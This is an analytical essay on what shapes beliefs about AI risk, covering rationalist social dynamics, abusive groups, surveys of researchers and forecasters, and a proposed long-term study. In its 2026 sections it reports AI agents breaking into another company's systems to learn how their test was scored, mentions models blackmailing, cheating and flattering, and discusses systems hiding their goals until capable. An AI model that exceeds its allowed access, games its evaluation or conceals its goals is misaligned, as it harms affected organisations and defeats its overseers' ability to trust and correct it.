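
In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people, most of them involved in AI alignment, what their community made hard to say or even think about. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about 30, and turned the experiences of about ten into 23 anonymous vignettes. The people described could correct the drafts.

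Several of the vignettes are about status. Hamlet, a young researcher, never asks stupid questions, because he came to find mentors and thinks they would ignore him if he seemed dim. Brabantio says nothing about AI policy, because stating any opinion would seem to declare his loyalty to a whole set of other opinions. Taurus has doubts about Anthropic's deal with Google for computing power, but he doesn't mention them to friends who work at Anthropic, partly because he may apply for a job there.

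The other two mechanisms also appear. During his first week in Berkeley, Romeo felt he had come home to people who took the end of the world seriously, so he evidently took it seriously before he arrived. Aaron, who used to run a local effective altruism group, had defended some of the movement's opinions without fully understanding them and nudged his members to do the same.

None of the 23 vignettes describes a person who secretly thinks AI is harmless, though Fang comes closest. He wants to ask whether people make dubious assumptions about AI, but most of his friends and colleagues belong to the movement, and he fears losing them if he reaches a different conclusion. Most of the others withhold views about organisations, colleagues and strategy, and some hide additional alarm. Othello suspects that his friend's work at an AI laboratory might conceivably end civilization, but finds this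 too awkward to mention. Such politeness would make the community look less worried about the laboratories than it is.

People talked about silence because the visitor asked about it. Bank employees would also have stories about things they don't say at work, and the visitor had no comparison group. The visitor also chose some of the vignettes because they were surprising. By the time the vignettes were published some months later, the people concerned had withdrawn or weakened their support for nine, including Aaron's, and strengthened it for three.

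A reader who had made several working visits to the Bay Area replied that more than a quarter of the guests at nearly every social event there worked in the reader's own office, which had not happened in Boston, Oxford or Washington. Researchers who depend on the same people for friendship and their next job can lose both by expressing an unpopular opinion.

### Why some groups turned abusive

Life in a few small groups was far more enclosed than this. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs around the rationalist community, some apparently harmless. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups and to others who remembered the community's early years. Some interviewees were Brennan's former partners, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend.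 These ties probably made the interviewees franker, but may also have made Brennan more inclined to believe them.

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader claimed special insight into a belief system based partly on a role-playing game. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader would discuss it with several others. If three thought he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. If each of four followers had a 30% chance of wrongly taking his side, he could find at least one supporter 76% of the time, so the objector should have treated that supporter's view as almost no evidence that the leader was right.

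The organisation Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and usually dated one another, and Leverage supplied meals, transport and a kind of therapy. Some of its teams came to believe in demons and eventually fought one another with occult rituals, while others stayed fairly normal. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame.

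Many members of the groups that went wrong were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, which made it harder for them to leave. But Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

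Brennan attributes much of the difference to how people spent their days. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, found jobs and wrote, while members of the troubled groups spent hours tensely discussing one another's motives, including whether eating the last chip showed selfishness. The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency fared better than teams whose members examined each other's minds in very long sessions. Leverage's teams kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest.

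This explanation is plausible, but groups that are already in trouble may be more likely to spend ten hours talking about their feelings. The comparison between teams within Leverage is more convincing because they shared an employer and a home, though more stable people may have chosen to work on cryptocurrency.

According to Brennan, fear of AI played a part. People who believed that humanity was about to die out, but lacked the skills to help, would join almost any project that promised to make them useful. But Blume also believed the stakes were enormous, so such a belief isn't enough to make a group abusive. Other rationalists sometimes added to the isolation without meaning to. Leverage's researchers had to defend their employer whenever they went to a party, so they went to fewer parties.

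The extreme case is the Zizians, a handful of vegan anarchists with radical beliefs about AI and other subjects, whom investigators have linked to six deaths. In February 2026 seven of them were in jail in three states and none of their cases had come to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The alleged leader will represent herself in a federal gun case, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). Brennan blames the violence on an obscure theory of decision-making, which the group took to mean that they must escalate whenever anyone threatened them. Brennan admits this is partly speculation, because the group has no former members to ask.

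### What the word "cult" adds

Sociologists of religion use the word "cult" more narrowly than newspapers do. Stark and Bainbridge used it for a group with new religious beliefs, and "sect" for a group that breaks away from an existing church. Neither term implied abuse. Since most people hear "cult" as an insult, many scholars now say "new religious movement" instead.

A high-demand group, whatever its beliefs, takes up most of its members' time or money, regulates private matters such as diet and marriage, discourages outside friendships and makes it hard to leave. A strict monastery fits this description, as does a surgeon's training for a few years. Such groups may have less power over people than their reputation suggests. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church (the "Moonies") never joined, and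 that most of those who did join left within two years. The church's remaining membership was therefore shaped largely by who chose to join and stay.

Leverage had several of these features, since its researchers depended on it for housing, work, friends and therapy. The rationalist community as a whole has milder versions of some of them. It has its own jargon and an urgent mission, and in Berkeley its members' work and social lives overlap. Fang's fear of losing his friends is a real deterrent to leaving, though clergymen who lose their faith face it too. But most rationalists are readers of a website and can leave by no longer reading it. Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a cult leader, has stayed out of efforts to organise the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, according to Brennan.

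Half a dozen groups can't show what thousands of readers are like. If each group had 30 members, the total of 180 would be a tiny fraction of LessWrong's readers but an alarming fraction of the people who live in Berkeley's group houses, so the rate depends on whom you count. It would also have to be compared with the rate among other young people in the Bay Area, where intense self-examination in groups was popular long before LessWrong, and nobody seems to have done this. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways.

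William Benzon, who writes about culture and cognitive science, has remarked that calling belief in AI doom a cult explains nothing. The label doesn't show whether people copied the belief from others, were rewarded for holding it, or already held it when they joined. It doesn't explain much about abusive groups either. Calling Leverage a cult, for example, doesn't explain why some of its researchers were fighting demons while others were working on a cryptocurrency.

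## Testing the explanations against surveys, forecasts and events

If friendships or grants explain what people believe about AI, those beliefs should be rare among people without those friendships or grants. Every explanation, including the rival one that people are responding to what AI systems can do, implies something about who holds the beliefs, when they change and what people outside the communities think.

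| Explanation | Who holds the beliefs | When the beliefs change | What outsiders think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expectation | People whose money or work depends on AI | After product launches, big investments and rivals' announcements | They follow the news, so they get excited and lose interest together |
| Promotion | People who gain if AI seems powerful | When the claims stop paying | They are unworried unless the publicity has reached them |
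| Religion | People who long for salvation or grew up with stories of it | Rarely, though the dates move | People without that longing or upbringing find the beliefs strange |
| Ideology | Transhumanists and people who learned from them | When people leave the movement | Researchers with other values don't share the beliefs |
| Institutions | People whom the AI safety community trained, hired or funded | When jobs and grants change | Experts who never joined are much less worried |
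| Conformity | People whose friends and colleagues believe | When respected colleagues change their minds, often all at once | People in sceptical circles are just as sure of the opposite |
| Evidence | People who know the systems well | Soon after surprising results, in either direction | They come to agree once they see the same results |

Several of these predictions overlap. People trained by the AI safety community usually have friends in it too, so finding that they worry more than others would fit both the institutional and conformity explanations. A change of mind after a new model appears fits both the evidence and shared-expectations explanations, because new models also bring headlines and investment. The predictions differ most for outsiders, so surveys of people who never joined these communities are especially useful.

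### Researchers outside the AI safety community

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times by writing to people who had published in leading conferences and journals.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of extinction or a similar disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
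| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The 2016 survey asked about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The 10% in the latest survey is for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which, like "existential risk", covers more than extinction.

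Most of these researchers have little to do with the AI safety community. In 2023 only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median 5% chance of disaster, the same as everyone else. Researchers evidently don't need social or financial ties to the AI safety community to put the risk well above zero.

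But if people give the same number however much they have thought about a subject, the number may mostly reflect how people answer questions about strange events. Someone with no idea how likely a disaster is may just pick a small round figure. The median's rise to 10% in 2024 counts against this, since a habit of picking 5% should have continued, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024 the figure was 51%.

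Researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. That fits both a response to evidence and a wave of shared excitement. Over the same 14 months, their median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5%. ChatGPT made researchers expect powerful AI much sooner, but whatever spread that belief did not automatically make the typical researcher more afraid of the technology.

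AGI specialists tend to expect AGI earlier than others. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which people who had attended AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Selection or conformity could produce such a gap, but it was only ten years, and the most-cited researchers had little to gain from predicting AGI when it was unfashionable.

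Members of the public are even further removed from technology communities. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Presumably few of them owned shares in an AI company or lived with someone who worked at one. They may have got the idea from films and news reports, however, so the result shows that the fear is widespread but not that people reached it independently. They also seem to give up little because of the belief. In the same survey, 85% of the people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

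### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Although the two events sound nearly the same, the median date in the latest survey was 2042 for the first and 2098 for the second. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition may explain part of it. A journalist can therefore use the same survey to report that researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years, or that they don't expect it until the 2090s.

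In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions in the 2023 survey were written from a doomer's point of view, and that some required respondents to assume that somebody would build human-level AI, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. Dietterich's complaint is fair for the questions that assumed human-level AI, but the main question about extinction did not. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

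Portfolio cites another survey, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This doesn't contradict the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, because people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The AI safety community may have persuaded the profession that extinction is possible, but most researchers don't consider it their main concern.

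### People who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey overstates how worried the profession is. Paul Christiano worked through an example in a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster would represent only about 20% of the profession. The same correction would reduce the latest figure from 51% to about 26%, which is still a large share.

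AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller than this. In 2023 its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But AI Impacts is close to the AI safety community, and some people who recognised its name may have declined for that reason. The survey also includes too few researchers from the leading laboratories, which now publish less at conferences, and these researchers may well expect more from AI than their colleagues at universities.

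Estimates of extinction risk were much higher in a more strongly self-selected group, the audience at a public event at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer to almost the same question was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times that of the researchers in 2023. The audience answered before the event began, so the event can't have caused the difference. Anyone who judged expert opinion by this audience would greatly overestimate how alarmed experts are.

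### What a short reading can change

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether sceptics are unworried because they have never encountered the arguments. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; an old warning about technology by the programmer Bill Joy; a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

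Their opinions hardly changed, and the changes could have been due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, but 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor test of what years of reading might do.

Field also found that 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term well, and perhaps ten of those were safety researchers, who learn such terms at work. The AI safety community may therefore have taught its members both the terms and their worry about AI.

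The most concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others. Field attributes this to their focus on future systems, which may be right, but a sceptic could equally say they would worry less if they understood how present systems work.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much longer test of disagreement. In its 2022 tournament, experts on AI and other dangers gave far higher chances of catastrophe than superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 participants together to find out why. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises what happened, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the version published in a scientific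 journal.

Half of the participants were worried experts, and most of the others were sceptical superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and discussing one another's arguments. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason.

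This is evidence that the disagreement doesn't come mainly from not having heard the other side, at least among people willing to spend two months on the question. It doesn't show that either side was ignoring evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1% should reach 20% only after seeing evidence about 250 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and a conversation seldom provides that.

The result also can't show whether friends and employers kept the two groups' views apart. Every participant went back to the same colleagues after each discussion, and a superforecaster who announced a 20% chance of existential catastrophe might have had to justify the change to them. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and it had no comparison group of people without such a community.

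The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years. The institute's Ezra Karger discussed these forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The sceptics thus accepted that AI could do terrible damage but expected it to take much longer, so an explanation that assumes they can't imagine a catastrophe would be wrong.

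One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A reader of the institute's summary on LessWrong thought such questions were also too vague, because escaping to an ordinary server is much easier than breaking into secure computing clusters and running there undetected, which for a large model would take a human team of engineers. Unless both sides agree beforehand which of these counts, each can later claim to have been right.

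### Experts who expected too little

Events have since settled some of the 2022 tournament's questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, members of the public predicted slower progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The heads of the leading laboratories expect much more progress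 than the median expert does.

The experts expected too little, which is a problem for anyone who treats high expectations as mere hype. If shared excitement or status-seeking had inflated their forecasts, the forecasts should have tended to be too high. Conformity may still have influenced the experts, but by making them more cautious, as one would expect in a field whose members remember the unmet promises of the 1980s.

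The experts' errors give only limited support to the forecasts of the laboratories' leaders. If the typical expert expects ten units of progress, a chief executive expects 100 and the actual figure is 30, both are badly wrong. The errors are also mostly about how AI systems score on tests, not how much companies gain from using the systems.

The errors also don't show who is right about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 the institute found no clear relationship between the tournament participants' views of long-term risk and their accuracy on short-term questions, including questions about AI progress.

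### Who changed their minds in 2026?

During 2026, AI agents from more than one laboratory accessed external computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. People worried about AI risk had been describing such events for years, so the incidents should have changed some minds if people were paying attention to evidence.

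Public debate changed a great deal. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

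Hubinger and Hinton had been worried long before the incidents, so their statements don't show that the incidents persuaded anyone. Christiano's statement comes closer to showing this because, although he too had spent years working on the danger, he apparently now expected it sooner. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

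The reaction in Washington is harder to interpret. Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal supporter of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Politicians had known about the break-in since July, but the burst of statements came within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. His posts had 142 million views on X. The incidents had already unsettled members of Congress, but many of them spoke up only when many others did, as the conformity explanation predicts.

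Some sceptics did not change their minds. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argued that an AI would struggle to make a virus that could kill everyone. He compared the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Whether an event should change someone's mind depends on their reasons, and a break-in by software hardly affects Xing's argument, so he had little reason to drop it.

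The only survey of researchers conducted after the summer is too small to support firm conclusions. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Nearly 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, compared with 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. But with 103 respondents, chance could shift the result by nine or ten points, and the two surveys used different samples and questions. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

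The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed to find out, because in late spring, before the break-in, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. If it asked the same people again, it could see whether the worried, the sceptical or both had changed their estimates, and by how much.

### People who use the systems all day

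Axios contrasts a manager who uses AI to search and to tidy up her emails with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. The manager doesn't understand the fuss. The employee has used models weeks before their release and seen early results from later ones, and he finds it obvious that AI will change the world or end it.

The insider clearly has evidence that the outsider lacks. But he also spends his evenings and weekends with people who talk about AI curing cancer or wiping out humanity, so the two differ in more than their knowledge of the models. Almost everyone who gets early access to a new model starts working with enthusiastic or frightened colleagues at the same time.

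Exposure can also teach people one thing and mislead them about another. A doctor in an emergency ward knows better than most people what a motorcycle crash does to the body, but she may overestimate how often riders crash because she never meets the ones who got home safely. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to provoke bad behaviour in models knows what a model did in her tests, but she isn't necessarily a good judge of how often models will do it in ordinary use, or of whether governments would respond in time. The manager's experience can mislead her too, if she concludes from using an email assistant that nothing more capable exists.

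People with similar access don't all reach the same estimate of the risk. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of the main laboratories, published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number from safety teams. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

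Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, offered a more useful comparison. According to International Business Times, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, the difference must come largely from whom each company hires or what colleagues tell one another, because the two companies' models are about equally capable. But this is one man's impression, formed while he was growing unhappy with both employers.

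An AI laboratory could separate the effect of using its models from the effect of working among its staff. It could recruit 200 outside programmers, give a random half of them its newest model to use at home for three months, and question all of them before and after. If the half with the model became more worried or more hopeful than the other half, the influence of laboratory colleagues would not explain the difference.

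### Could anything prove the worriers wrong?

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three men founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI agents and hopes to automate all work. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, since their business would be helping to destroy the world if the book were right. That is a reason to check their argument, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make roughly as follows:

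1. A theory about AI is credible only if it has support from evidence that could have gone against it.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares say that present methods of training will give AI systems alien goals, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are strong enough.
3. When today's systems are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the companies trained them to seem friendly. When the systems misbehave, the two count it as support.
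4. So nothing that today's systems do could count against the theory, and we have no good reason to believe it.

They illustrate the third premise with a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, and his friendly manner can't rule it out, but nobody believes this without a specific sign of it. They also argue that the book's own examples of misbehaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, suggest human motives rather than alien ones, because people do these things. They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar comparison to religion in September 2026, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

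Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some arguments are logical rather than empirical. They argued that if a system would hide its goals only once it was clever enough to succeed, a safe future and a dangerous one would look the same for now, so the good behaviour of present systems would be little evidence of future safety. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

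The first reply is sound, but worriers who rely on it have to apply it consistently. If good behaviour today is poor evidence of safety because both theories predict it, then bad behaviour today is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely under the dangerous theory than under the other. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want to count the blackmail while discounting the millions of polite conversations. The cookie example also has a weakness, because we know from long experience that colleagues very rarely poison one another, but nobody has any experience of a machine cleverer than all of them.

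Barnett and colleagues also have a theory that needs testing. They think developers will make AI safe by releasing it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this theory. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the other company mainly to find out how their test was scored, and the essay had already listed such cheating among the more plausible dangers. The companies also noticed the problem and paused some of their work. But agents that pursued a goal nobody had intended would hardly surprise Yudkowsky and Soares, so the same incidents fit their theory about as well.

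The next few years should be more informative. If agents become much more capable while serious incidents become rarer, repeated fixing is working, and the worriers should lower their estimates of the risk. If incidents get worse despite the fixes, Barnett and his colleagues should raise theirs. Yudkowsky could still answer that a clever enough system would behave well until it was too late. He might be right, but he would then have no observation to offer sceptics, who could reasonably remain unconvinced.

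### Interviews before, during and after

To separate the causes of these beliefs, researchers would have to question people before they join an AI laboratory or the AI safety community and keep questioning them after they leave. They could recruit 2,000 students and young programmers, including many who would never join either, and interview them every six months for ten years. Each time, they would record the participants' estimates and reasons, the models they had used, what they earned from AI and what their closest friends thought. They would also ask participants what would change their minds.

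The first interviews would measure selection, and researchers could use training programmes to measure influence. Suppose a fellowship admits the 50 best of its 1,000 applicants. The 25 who barely got in are probably much like the 25 who barely missed. If both groups start out giving catastrophe a 12% chance, and three years later the first group says 20% and the second 13%, the fellowship probably raised its members' estimates by about seven points. With so few people, the researchers would need to combine data from several programmes and years.

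This comparison wouldn't show whether the fellows had learned something true or only adopted their colleagues' opinion. To find out, the researchers could ask both groups to rate alarming and reassuring versions of the same experiment, and see whether the fellows judged the reassuring one more harshly.

People who leave would be just as informative. If Joan sold her shares, moved out of her flat and took a job at a hospital, and still expected AGI within five years, the money and the flatmates weren't sustaining her belief. If she came to expect AGI later over the next two years, even though the models kept improving, they probably had been. The researchers would also follow students who joined the department of her old professor, who thinks AGI is a century away, to see whether they grew more sceptical.

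Interviewing people on fixed dates would let researchers study the effects of unplanned events. If a new model came out or a break-in occurred between two rounds, they could see who changed their minds and whether those people's friends had changed theirs first. Short, more frequent questionnaires would help, since an opinion can spread through a whole community in six months.

The main practical difficulty would be keeping in touch with people who lose interest in AI, since they would have little reason to keep answering questions about it. Paying them would help. Participants who expect AGI by 2030 might also object that a ten-year study would finish too late to be useful to them. But the first comparisons would be ready after two or three years, and the fellowships could begin with their next round of applicants, who already fill in a form.
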